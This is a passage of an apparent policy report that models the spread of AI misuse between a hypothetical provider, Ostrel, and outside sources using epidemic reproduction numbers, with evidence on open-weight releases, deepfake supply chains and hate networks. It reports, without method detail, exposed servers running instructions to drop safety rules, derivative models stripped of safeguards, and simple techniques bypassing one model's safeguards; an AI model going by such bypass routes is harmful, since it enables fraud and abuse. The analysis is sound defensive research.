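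Ostrel would do better to stop its fraudsters from recruiting people anywhere than to focus on recruits who join Ostrel. Closing accounts that circulate scam scripts might reduce recruitment both to Ostrel and elsewhere, if the scripts also reach people on other services. A 9 per cent reduction outside Ostrel would achieve as much as the 80 per cent reduction on it, but Ostrel has no direct control over what happens outside.

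The feedback can also work in Ostrel's favour. Suppose the transfer in each direction is 0.2 instead of 0.3, which puts the system-wide number at 0.98, and ten people a month take up the fraud outside Ostrel without learning it from anyone. New cases then settle at 500 a month outside and 200 a month on Ostrel, of which 100 are arrivals. If Ostrel reduces its R to 0.1, the formula s/(1 − R) with 100 arrivals gives 111 new cases a month, but the true level is 40. The formula underestimates the benefit of Ostrel's enforcement because it treats arrivals as fixed. In fact, fewer fraudsters on Ostrel means fewer recruits outside, so arrivals eventually fall from 100 to 36.

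### When the outside sustains itself

This depends on transfer within the outside being below 1. If it is 1.2 instead of 0.9, and transfer in each direction between Ostrel and the outside is still 0.3, the system-wide number is 1.31. Stopping all recruiting on Ostrel's own service would lower the number only to 1.27, and if Ostrel shut down, it would still be 1.2.

This is because the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is at least as large as every entry on its diagonal. If we leave out every case on Ostrel and everyone those cases ever recruited, the remaining fraudsters still multiply by 1.2 in each generation. Including the omitted cases can only add to the total, since no entry in the matrix is negative. The type reproduction number is also undefined at this point, because the chain that one case starts outside Ostrel has no finite average size. Kuniya concludes that when one group can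 sustain the infection by itself, interventions restricted to the other cannot control it.

It may be hard to tell whether the outside is in this state. "Everything outside Ostrel" covers many different places, and an average can hide growth in one of them. Suppose a quarter of the outside cases belong to one forum where each fraudster recruits 1.2 others in the forum, while the rest recruit 0.8 among themselves. The average is 0.9, which looks safe. Starting from 100 cases, the total falls to 90, 84 and 82 over three generations, but the forum's share keeps growing, and the total rises from the fourth generation on. A matrix with a separate row and column for the forum would have shown a 1.2 on the diagonal from the start.

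In models of real diseases, a reproduction number for a single place can also fail to show whether the disease will persist there. *The role of mobility and health disparities on the transmission dynamics of Tuberculosis* considers two regions with little movement between them, whose reproduction numbers in isolation would be about 1.42 and 0.14. Tuberculosis persists in both, although at a lower level in the second. *Spatial Heterogeneity, Host Movement and Mosquito-Borne Disease Transmission* calculates one reproduction number for a whole landscape of patches, because people's movements can sustain malaria in a patch where it would otherwise die out.

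### Traffic in one direction

Seeds are truly external if people come to Ostrel from outside but Ostrel's fraudsters recruit nobody elsewhere. The lower left entry of the matrix is then zero, and the eigenvalues are the two numbers on the diagonal. With 0.5 on Ostrel and 0.9 outside, the system-wide number is 0.9 and the fraud dies out everywhere.

If R is 1.2 outside Ostrel, the fraud grows everywhere, including on Ostrel. If a generation takes a month, the number of fraudsters outside rises by 20 per cent a month, and so does the number arriving on Ostrel. Ostrel's caseload soon grows at the same rate. A month with 20 arrivals would have about 34 new cases in all. A year later there would be 178 arrivals a month and 306 new cases, even though R on Ostrel had stayed at 0.5. Anyone who estimated R from Ostrel's totals alone would get 1.2 and conclude that the fraud was sustaining itself there.

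If Ostrel cut its R to 0.1 at the start of that year, it would have about 195 new cases a month by the end instead of 306. That would spare many victims, but the number would still grow by 20 per cent a month. Only a change outside Ostrel, or a barrier to arrivals, could alter that growth rate.

The direction of spread between platforms matters as much as the amount. *Epidemic spread in interconnected directed networks* (2017) examines two networks in which infection can pass from the first to the second but never back, so the first behaves as if it were isolated. If the first network's own reproduction number is below 1, it can become free of the disease even while the reproduction number of the whole system is above 1. A platform in that position would get rid of its fraudsters while the people they had taught carried on elsewhere. Its managers could truthfully report success even though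 a government counting victims would see no success.

### Cattle, badgers and the direction of spread

Bovine tuberculosis in Great Britain shows how hard these questions are to answer with real data. Cattle and badgers in the same area usually carry identical strains, which shows that their infections are linked but not which species infects which. Brooks-Pollock and Wood (2015) fitted a two-host matrix to the published evidence in *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers*.

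Brooks-Pollock and Wood concluded that the reproduction number for direct transmission among cattle was about 0.94, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 0.99, and that the number for badgers was probably no more than 1. In high-incidence herds, the number for cattle had to be above 1. Earlier studies, most of which looked at one species at a time, had estimated 1.01 to 4.9 for cattle and 1.03 to 1.35 for badgers. Those estimates don't show that each species can sustain the disease alone, because a study of cattle that leaves out badgers also counts infections that pass through badgers and return to cattle. It therefore estimates the type reproduction number.

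They also found that when both type reproduction numbers are above 1 and finite, the host with the larger one has the smaller reproduction number for spread within its own type. In the first Ostrel example, likewise, the type reproduction number is 1.4 for Ostrel and 1.08 for the outside, although each fraudster on Ostrel recruits only 0.5 others there and each one outside recruits 0.9 others outside. A regulator who compared 1.4 with 1.08 would wrongly blame Ostrel.

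Two events helped establish the direction in which tuberculosis spreads between badgers and cattle. In a large trial, culling badgers reduced new outbreaks in cattle herds, which indicates that badgers infect cattle. In 2001, a foot-and-mouth epidemic interrupted routine tuberculosis testing of cattle, and the proportion of infected badgers roughly doubled. This suggests that cattle infect badgers too. Ostrel could learn something similar from a change in its own enforcement. If arrivals from elsewhere fell some months after a crackdown, at least some of the earlier arrivals had probably belonged to chains that began on Ostrel.

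The trial also shows how much a few arrivals can matter. An earlier analysis, which assumed that cattle do not infect badgers, estimated that 5.7 per cent of cattle infections came directly from badgers, rising to 52 per cent when onward spread among cattle was included. The confidence intervals were very wide, at 0.09 to 25 per cent and 9 to 100 per cent respectively, so even a major field trial left the role of the outside source poorly known.

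Controlling that source had limited effects in the model. With cattle-to-cattle transmission at 0.94, cutting transmission among badgers from 0.6 to zero shortened the time to eradication in cattle from 92 years to 64. With cattle-to-cattle transmission above 1, no control of badgers could eradicate the disease in cattle. Brooks-Pollock and Wood deliberately kept the model simple and left out, for example, how culling disturbs the surviving badgers.

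### Hate communities on six platforms

The closest evidence from online platforms concerns hate speech. *Online hate network spreads malicious COVID-19 content* (Velásquez, Leahy et al., 2021) mapped links between hate communities on Facebook, VKontakte, Instagram, Gab, Telegram and 4Chan. The first three actively moderate content, and the others do so much less. The study covered 1,245 communities, such as pages, groups and channels, that published 29.77 million posts between June 2019 and March 2020. It classified a community as hateful if at least two of its 20 most recent posts contained hate content.

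They then followed more than 12,100 links that members had posted to other communities and accounts. The links connected 341 of the hate communities, or 27 per cent, into a single component that spanned platforms. About 41 per cent of the cross-platform links led from VKontakte to Telegram. Some routes bypassed a platform's controls. For example, Facebook automatically blocked links to 4Chan, but a Facebook user could link to a VKontakte group that linked to 4Chan.

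Traffic between platforms went both ways. Extremist groups attracted followers on the large moderated platforms with pages that stayed just within the rules, then sent those they trusted to Telegram or Gab, where they could speak openly. Material could develop there and later return to the original platform through a link. Velásquez and colleagues warn that moderators who looked only at Facebook might think they had largely removed hateful content and separated the communities behind it, while those communities were still connected through other platforms. Material could then reappear on a platform that had seemed rid of it.

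This is good evidence that a platform's "outside" can include people its own users sent there, but it doesn't show that the system was above the threshold. Velásquez and colleagues didn't estimate a reproduction number, and a link is evidence that a route exists, but not of how many people took it or started posting hate as a result. Nearly three quarters of the hate communities were also not in the main connected component, though they may have had connections that public links don't reveal.

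The study also concerns content, which anyone can copy easily. Misusing AI may require a suitable model, some skill and a way to make money, so a link to a scam script may lead fewer people to run the scam than a link to a hateful post leads people to read it. A finished bot removes more of those obstacles than a script does. Nobody appears to have mapped in comparable detail the routes AI misuse takes between providers.

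Velásquez and colleagues doubted that lightly moderated platforms would cooperate, since some had formed in reaction to moderation elsewhere, so they looked for measures that other platforms could take without their help. In their main proposal, "bilateral link engineering", two willing platforms use a map of the network to estimate how many indirect connections exist between them. Each then concentrates its moderators on the material that passes through it, which raises the risk of detection and sanctions on that route. In their mathematical model, this pushes hateful material onto longer paths, which delays it and gives moderators more chances to catch it. The platforms don't have to exchange sensitive data.

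Velásquez and colleagues describe two alternatives as far more challenging. A platform could cap the size of communities or introduce other content to dilute their focus. The researchers checked their formulas against simulations and found that growth curves from real outbreaks had similar shapes, but they did not test the measures on a platform.

Longer paths make each generation take longer, which slows growth but doesn't change the system-wide number. Better detection along the way reduces the matrix entries for transfer between places. In the Ostrel example, if the number outside Ostrel were 0.9, preventing just under half of the transfer in one direction would be enough to bring the system-wide number below 1. If the number outside were 1.2, the same detection would reduce how many fraudsters reach Ostrel, but the fraud would keep growing elsewhere and some of it would still reach Ostrel.

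## What open-weight releases and other providers supply

This report has so far assumed that 20 seeds a month reach Ostrel. For measles, the equivalent number is a count of infected travellers. But an open-weight release's contribution depends on what people do with the model afterwards, because the release does not by itself put a fraudster on Ostrel.

### How misuse reaches a platform

Alma, Bruno and Carl are hypothetical fraudsters. Alma practises on a downloaded model until she has a set of messages that work, then signs up with Ostrel because its model writes more persuasively. Bruno runs the same fraud on a rival service until the company closes his account, and he joins Ostrel the next day. Carl uses only a model he downloaded.

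Alma is most like an imported infection. Bruno also seeds misuse on Ostrel, although he has only moved there from another service. Carl isn't a case on Ostrel, although his victims lose just as much money.

Suppose 8 of Ostrel's 20 monthly seeds are like Alma and 12 are like Bruno, while another 100 people a month do what Carl does. At R = 0.6, Ostrel has 20/0.4 = 50 new cases a month. If every open-weight model disappeared and nothing else changed, the 12 seeds like Bruno would still lead to 12/0.4 = 30 new cases a month. Neither figure includes the 100 people like Carl, who never appear in Ostrel's records. These numbers are invented, and no provider appears to have published real ones.

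Unlike a virus, which needs a person to carry it across a border, a method can reach a platform as text, so an existing customer can also be a seed. If Alma posts her messages on a forum before she joins Ostrel, and a long-standing Ostrel customer starts using them, that customer is a seed because the cause of the case is outside the platform. Ostrel would miss such seeds if it looked only at new accounts.

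Misuse can also move off a platform, as when the surveillance system designed with Claude for Mali's intelligence service ended up running on a local model.

### A download is an exposure

Not every download of an open-weight model should be counted as a case of misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month from a single hosting site. Three million downloads would lead to 30 new misuse cases a month if one in 100,000 resulted in misuse, and 3,000 if one in 1,000 did.

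Casper and colleagues explain that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, across different countries, and that their spread and use are hard to track. An automated system can also download the same model many times.

Outsiders can find some of these models because their owners have left them open to the internet. A popular program for running models at home normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for these servers for 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. A little over 30 per cent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone who finds an unprotected server can use its model without an account, while the owner pays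 for the electricity.

The total of 175,108 servers is higher than the number available on any given day. Thirty-six per cent of the servers appeared exactly once. About 23,000 (13 per cent) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the sightings. About 5,000 servers were both highly capable and highly available, and were online 87 per cent of the time on average.

At least 201 servers, about one in 870, ran a standard instruction that told the model to drop its safety rules. SentinelOne calls this a lower bound because the scan could read only the instructions that servers disclosed. The count doesn't measure misuse, since an owner might use such a model to write violent fiction, and a fraudster could write love letters on a model with every safeguard in place. The researchers saw servers and their settings, but not who was sending requests or why. Reuters listed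 scams, hacking and harassment among the potential illicit uses, but the study did not count how often these happened.

### Old models and new releases

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so released models accumulate. Old models keep supplying seeds because new people keep discovering what they can do. If everyone inclined to romance fraud had already tried an old model, its continued availability would bring Ostrel nobody new. A new release adds more seeds for a while, as curious people try it and write tutorials.

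A simple way to describe this is as a constant background with pulses on top. In the month that comes k months after a release,

seeds = b + A × dᵏ,

where b is the background, A is the number of extra seeds in the month of the release, and d is the fraction of the extra seeds that remains from one month to the next. If there are several releases, each contributes its own pulse. For illustration, let b be 20, A be 60 and d be one half. The release then brings 60 extra seeds in its first month, 30 in the next and 15 in the one after, for a total of 120. With R at 0.6 and one month per generation, Ostrel would see the following:

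| Month | Seeds | New cases on Ostrel |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 110 |
| 2 | 50 | 116 |
| 3 | 35 | 105 |
| 4 | 28 | 90 |
| 6 | 22 | 69 |
| 12 | 20 | 51 |

New cases peak a month after the seeds do, because the people who arrived in the first month are still recruiting. In total, the release causes 300 extra cases (120/0.4). If Ostrel's managers introduced a new rule in month 3, they would see cases fall for the rest of the year and might well credit the rule, even if R had not changed.

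If such releases came every four months, the pulses would overlap. Seeds would average 50 a month, and new cases would range from about 99 to 144, averaging 125. A background of 50 with no pulses would give the same long-run average.

A release may also leave the background permanently higher, but this is harder to establish. Suppose each release permanently added two seeds a month. After ten releases, the background would have risen from 20 to 40 seeds a month, and Ostrel would have 100 new cases a month even in quiet periods. If the same people swapped their old model for the new one, the background would stay at 20.

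The server scans are weak evidence that people keep their old models. The average number of models on a server rose from three in March to four by the autumn, and the same three model families were the top three whether SentinelOne counted sightings, servers or days online. But the scans cover owners of exposed servers in general, and fraudsters may behave differently.

### How far behind open models are

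The lag between closed and open models determines when a new capability becomes permanently available. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The estimate is based on an index that combines results from many tests. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, so by this measure the lag had not shortened.

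In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry estimated a longer lag for cyber capability. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it had fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

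The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that open models trailed the frontier by less in cyber than in general capabilities, whereas Epoch AI found that they trailed by more. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber capabilities resembled those of a closed model released four months earlier, while its overall capabilities resembled those of one released six months earlier.

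How far open models appear to lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private figure could be too high, because people often run private tests through outside companies that may serve a degraded version of an open model. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, reports that open models lag by about seven months in judging photographs of half-assembled furniture. It also gives a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

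GLM-5.3 is an example of such a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai released the weights before the end of the month. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, later used the model to attack a web browser in an experiment.

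In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never got past those of Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's estimate, however, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both can be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview, but less well.

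The lag may hardly matter for romance fraud, which relies on fluent messages that open models have been able to write for years. It would matter if, for example, Ostrel's newest model could hold a convincing live video call and no open model could. Fraudsters would then have to learn the method on Ostrel or another closed service until the open models caught up.

Even then, Ostrel's seeding rate could fall as open models catch up. Suppose that while open models are behind, 100 people a month learn the fraud on them and 20 move to Ostrel for better results. Once the open models are nearly as good, 300 people a month learn it, but only 15 move. Ostrel's new cases would settle at about 38 a month instead of 50, while the number of people who stay outside Ostrel would rise from 80 to 285 a month. Open models' lower prices could strengthen this effect. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack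 cost about $85 with two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model.

### Modified copies

After a developer releases an open-weight model, other people often publish modified copies, called derivative models, and some of these no longer refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face alone hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

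Those 6,500 models are a small part of the site. Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, analysed 760,460 of its models, and 6,500 would be less than 1 per cent of even that earlier total. The count is also a poor guide to how many people use them. Two of the 6,500 might be the same model compressed in different ways for different computers, and one popular model could have more users than a thousand others together.

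The first modified copy of a new model probably matters most, because other people can use it instead of modifying the model themselves. Later copies add little to the seeding rate but make it harder to reduce. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3, for example, somebody uploaded a modified version explicitly marketed for cyberattacks, which the hosting site took down in early October. In November Stokel-Walker found modified versions by other people and another from the same uploader, whose own tests showed it refusing only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

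People disagree about how much harm these copies do. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the results to everyone is different. In Ostrel's terms, a ready-made copy would mainly add people like Alma and Carl, who lack the skill or patience to make their own. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, replied that a model without them simply answers questions, which doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. That is a good reason not to count 6,500 models as 6,500 cases of misuse, but we can't infer from it how many cases they lead to.

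### Sexual deepfakes

Researchers have traced the supply chain in more detail for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model gets from its developer to an abuser. A small number of developers release general-purpose image or video generators, and hosting sites distribute them. People with some technical skill adapt them for sexual content and upload the results, often to the same sites, where others adapt them again. Some versions end up in applications that anyone can use within minutes. More expert users can run a model at home instead.

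In April 2022, OpenAI announced an image generator that ran only on its own servers, with filtered training data, blocked words and account checks. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it for deepfakes of individuals. In August, another company released the weights of its own generator. That model was trained on data containing a lot of sexual material, and its only technical barrier was a filter that users could switch off.

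Abusers at first used the released model mostly for fake images of celebrities. Over the following months, other people published add-on software that let users without expertise target almost anyone with photographs online. So the largest pulse of misuse may come weeks or months after a release, when somebody turns the model into an easy-to-use tool.

Cases of the harm that followed are hard to count. Kamachee and colleagues cite 34 providers of such images whose websites had more than 24 million visitors in one month of 2023, but visitor counts, like download counts, measure exposure rather than cases. They also cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to the tip line of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These reports include other kinds of child exploitation, and several can concern one offender.

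Kamachee and colleagues counted search results to find out which video generators people were using in 2025. They began with ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. Of the more than 50 sites, apps and chat servers they considered, only a few let them count sexual and non-sexual results separately. They chose a site for sharing modified models, an archive that preserves that site's models against removal by moderators, and six Reddit forums.

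For each family, they calculated its share of the sexual results and its share of the non-sexual ones. Dividing the first share by the second shows whether people use the family disproportionately for sexual content. The results for one leading family were:

| What they counted | Share of non-sexual results | Share of sexual results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results on Reddit | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 |
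| Modified models on the sharing site and archive | 41.2% | 62.0% | 1.50 |
| Videos on the sharing site | 90.6% | 94.1% | 1.04 |

Use is clearly concentrated. On Reddit, this family and one other accounted for almost 86 per cent of the sexual results. But concentration doesn't always mean that a model is especially suited to sexual content. The family accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos and 91 per cent of the non-sexual ones, so it was the most popular video generator on that site for both.

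None of these counts measures deepfake abuse directly. Kamachee and colleagues assume that people use the same models for non-consensual content as for sexual content in general. This is plausible, but the results also include videos of invented people and of adults who agreed to appear. A Reddit search can return complaints about a model as well as videos made with it, and one prolific user can produce hundreds of results. None of the counts includes private use. The counts are therefore better evidence of which models dominate than of how many people misuse them.

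Closed services contribute too. In Kamachee and colleagues' Reddit sample, a closed video generator whose provider deliberately allows sexual content accounted for 12.7 per cent of the sexual results. People discussed it less in sexual forums than in general ones, with a ratio of 0.58, against 1.39 for the leading open family. If its provider became stricter, some of its users might move to another service, as Bruno did.

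New releases don't always increase supply. In November 2022, the company behind the August image generator released a second version after filtering sexual material out of the training data. On the sharing site, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models adapted for sexual content that derived from the first version and only 186 from the second. They take this as evidence that filtering works.

Filtering may explain less of the 199-fold difference in sexual models than it seems to. The first version had 49 sexual models for every 100 non-sexual ones and the second had 20, a ratio about two and a half times lower. These figures imply that the first version also had about 80 times as many non-sexual models, so most of the difference comes from the second version being less popular for every purpose. However, the filtering probably caused part of that unpopularity. In forum posts that Kamachee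 and colleagues quote, users complained that the second version was bad at sexual content, celebrities and artists.

Users who disliked the second version could keep the first, since it was already in the stock. Something similar happened in May 2025, when the sharing site banned models made to recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another hosting site, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. News reports still described the ban as a major blow to deepfake makers, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get around them. The ban could have cut the number of new users substantially while leaving the stock almost intact.

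The deepfake evidence mostly concerns people like Carl, who do everything outside the large closed services. It doesn't show how many later move to such a service. But if misuse of text models is as concentrated, one release could seed misuse on many platforms at once. Ostrel and its rivals would then see new cases rise together, and each might wrongly suspect the others had driven their fraudsters out.

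## How users of AI differ from hosts of a disease

If one release starts the same misuse on several platforms at once, many of the new misusers will never have met one another. A virus can't spread that way, because it has to pass from one host to the next. The formula s/(1 − R) comes from the study of disease hosts. People who misuse AI differ from those hosts in several ways that affect both how long misuse persists and how much Ostrel's managers can learn from R.

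### Taking up misuse without contact

People take up many things partly because others have and partly for reasons of their own. Frank Bass published a model of this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He tested it on sales of eleven products, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. In the Bass model, a person who has not yet adopted a product does so in the next month with a chance of

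p + qF,

where F is the share of potential buyers who have already adopted it. The number p stands for outside influence, such as advertising or news reports, and q stands for imitation.

If q is zero, nobody imitates anyone else, and the share who have adopted after t months is 1 − e^(−pt). Suppose 10,000 of Ostrel's customers would be willing to try romance fraud, and each month 2 per cent of those who haven't started get the idea from press reports. R is zero throughout, because no fraudster recruits anyone, but about 2,100 customers will have started after one year, 3,800 after two and 7,000 after five.

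In Bass's model, adopters influence others forever. *Diffusion of new products with recovering consumers* (Fibich, 2017) adds a rate r at which they stop. While hardly anyone has adopted, each adopter brings in q/r others on average, so q/r corresponds to R. The table compares three cases, each with 10,000 customers and one month per generation.

| Outside influence | R at the start | People who have taken up the fraud after a year |
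|---|---|---|
| None, but 100 fraudsters at the start | 0.6 | Fewer than 250 |
| 2 per cent a month | 0 | About 2,100 |
| 2 per cent a month | 0.6 | About 3,600 |

R is the same in the first and last rows, but the totals differ by a factor of about 15. Halving R in the last row would reduce the total only to about 2,700. Fibich also points out that all potential adopters in this model eventually adopt, so imitation affects only how soon they do, whereas a disease below the threshold can leave most people uninfected.

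Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, studied behaviour that people can give up and take up again. If some people start without any contact, there is no longer a threshold, and they write that R₀ has no obvious definition. They applied their model to obesity among participants in a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts. Each year, about 2 per cent of non-obese participants became obese regardless of their contacts, and each obese contact raised that rate by 0.5 percentage points. About 4 per cent of obese participants stopped being obese each year.

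With these rates, the model predicts that obesity will level off at about 42 per cent. Without any contagion, it would still level off at 2/(2 + 4), or 33 per cent. By the same rates, one obese person in an otherwise non-obese population would lead only about 0.5 others to become obese. Even that may be too high if friends gain weight together for shared reasons.

Customers who take up fraud after reading a newspaper count as seeds, so the formula s/(1 − R) still works if s includes them. But the number of these seeds depends on how many of the service's customers are willing to commit fraud, whereas models of imported disease often assume a constant number of arrivals.

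Publicity seems to draw people to AI misuse. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes, notes that activity on technical forums rose sharply after press coverage of tools such as DeepNude, which made fake nude images. It also cites investigations that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that alerts people to a harmful use they hadn't thought of. They acknowledge that some public concern may be necessary before companies build defences.

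Criminal hackers seem to depend more on contact with one another. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on 97,895 discussions with possible links to AI, posted on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025. The researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely and conclude that the role of chatbots as hacking instructors is overstated. Newcomers value social connections and a sense of identity as much as the knowledge, and those with little skill get more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools. This suggests that q matters a great deal for hacking. However, everyone in the sample used a forum, so the study would have missed people who learned alone.

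### Willing hosts

People who misuse AI often go looking for a way to do it, whereas people try to avoid measles. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users ask for AI-generated sexual images of real people and others make them. In 41 days they counted 16,876 requests, about a fifth of all posts. They matched only 23 per cent of the requests to a response, but the share that received one is probably higher because their method relied on recognising faces.

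Many of the people asking could not make such images themselves, and some would presumably learn if they had the chance. Of the 61 most active providers who posted under a name, 17 also gave practical advice, such as on hardware or training a model. Requests also peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads, so willing people gather around a source, unlike the hosts of a disease. It is unclear how many people were waiting, because 91 per cent of posts were anonymous and one person can make many requests.

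Willingness makes R high at first, since a fraudster who offers to teach the method doesn't have to persuade anyone. It also makes R fall quickly, because the keenest people join first. Suppose Ostrel has 1,000 willing people and an R of 1.5, and 200 of them are five times as easy to recruit as the rest. Once those 200 have joined, R falls to 0.67, even though 800 willing people remain. The fraud would then subside without any action by Ostrel.

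A new tool can reverse this. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that finished software attracts people with little skill or weak motives, such as those who hack or deceive for fun. If a ready-to-use bot made the remaining 800 people as easy to recruit as the first 200 had been, R would rise to 3.3.

Something similar may have happened with sexual deepfakes. An earlier technique needed about 20 clear photographs of the target, which made celebrities the easiest choice. It would have been of little use to someone who wanted to humiliate a classmate. Current tools can work from one photograph, and 75 per cent of the requests Cui and colleagues counted were for images of people who were not celebrities.

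Newcomers can also refill the pool, as births do for measles. Suppose all 1,000 people are equally easy to recruit, R is 1.5 before any of them joins the fraud, and 40 willing but inexperienced customers sign up each month. The fraud could then continue indefinitely without seeds, which makes it sustained spread. It would average 40 new cases a month, with each fraudster recruiting one other on average. If R had started at 0.6, the newcomers would not be enough to keep the fraud going.

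Nobody knows how large such pools are. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, but that there was limited systematic data on how common criminal misuse was.

People who misuse AI can also choose whether to pass a method on, unlike a person with measles. A fraudster may refuse to train a future competitor, or charge for lessons and recruit as many people as possible. On 4chan, some providers seemed to want recognition, while others used free images to advertise paid work. Hughes and colleagues expect criminals to compete for customers and hacked computers, and report encouraging signs that saturated markets and the safeguards in AI models are limiting new kinds of harm.

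### When one contact is not enough

The simple formula assumes that a fraudster's chance of recruiting someone does not depend on what other fraudsters do. Centola and Macy argue in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that this assumption often fails for costly, risky or controversial behaviour. They define a complex contagion as one that a person adopts only after contact with two or more different sources.

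If one meeting with a sick person causes infection with probability P, the probability of infection after E meetings is 1 − (1 − P)^E, so repeated meetings with the same person can be enough to spread a disease. In a complex contagion, a person adopts a behavior only after exposure to more than one source, so a hundred conversations with one enthusiast would have no effect.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people may need several sources before adopting a behaviour. Joining may be worthwhile only when others have joined, a claim may be hard to believe until several people confirm it, the behaviour may seem unacceptable until friends do it, or a gathering may generate the necessary emotion. The second and third seem most relevant to Ostrel. A potential fraudster may want to hear from more than one person that the method earns money and few people get caught.

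*The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, illustrates the extreme case, in which a single seed cannot start an outbreak because everyone needs contact with two infected people. Suppose, more realistically, that each fraudster on Ostrel tells six acquaintances about the method. Someone who hears about it from one fraudster has a 2 per cent chance of joining, and someone who then hears about it from a second has a 40 per cent chance.

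An isolated seed recruits 0.12 people on average, but two seeds with the same six acquaintances recruit about 2.5 between them. Twenty seeds would therefore directly recruit two or three people if they arrived separately and about 25 if they arrived as ten such pairs. No single R describes both cases. If Ostrel estimated R from the pairs, it would get about 1.2, which is ten times too high for isolated seeds. People who learned the fraud alone on a downloaded model might therefore cause fewer further cases than the same number of people from one criminal forum.

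Later research suggests that isolated seeds can still matter. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that links between distant groups speed up the spread if people occasionally adopt with fewer adopting contacts than they usually need. In networks of rural Chinese households, adding 10 per cent more random links sped up the spread more than adding 25 per cent more links between people who already shared a contact.

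Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated behaviour that people have a small chance of adopting after a few contacts and a larger chance after more, as in the Ostrel example. People in a close-knit group hear from several sources, but many of those contacts reach people who have already adopted, while random links reach more new people. Even under the most favourable conditions, close-knit networks did better by at least 5 per cent in only 22 per cent of the combinations tested. Their advantage shrank further when adopters remained influential for longer. A scam guide that stays online for years could reduce the advantage in the same way, because it gives a single source many more chances to persuade someone.

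It is unclear which kinds of AI misuse people take up only after hearing about them from several sources. Hughes and colleagues found many advertisements for "Dark AI", meaning models that supposedly have no safeguards, and many requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether these tools were useful. People who doubt such advertisements might well wait for several others to vouch for a tool. But a website that makes fake nude images may need only one photograph and a click, and Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six US cents per image, so a single advertisement could be enough to make someone try it.

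### Protection that works or fails for everyone

A vaccine protects people individually, so it may fail in one person and still work in the next, whereas an update to Ostrel's model changes what every customer can do with it at the same time.

Solferino's model of hate speech includes two kinds of protection: individual resistance, which people gradually gain and lose, and a setting of the platform's algorithm, which changes the rate of spread for everyone. But in the equations, resistant people take up hate speech as readily as others do, so the reproduction number depends on the platform's setting and not on how many people are resistant.

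Two protections with the same average effect can have very different results. Suppose R on Ostrel would be 2 without protection, and 20 seeds arrive each month. If 90 per cent of potential recruits were immune, R would be 0.2, and Ostrel would have 25 new cases a month, or 1,500 in five years.

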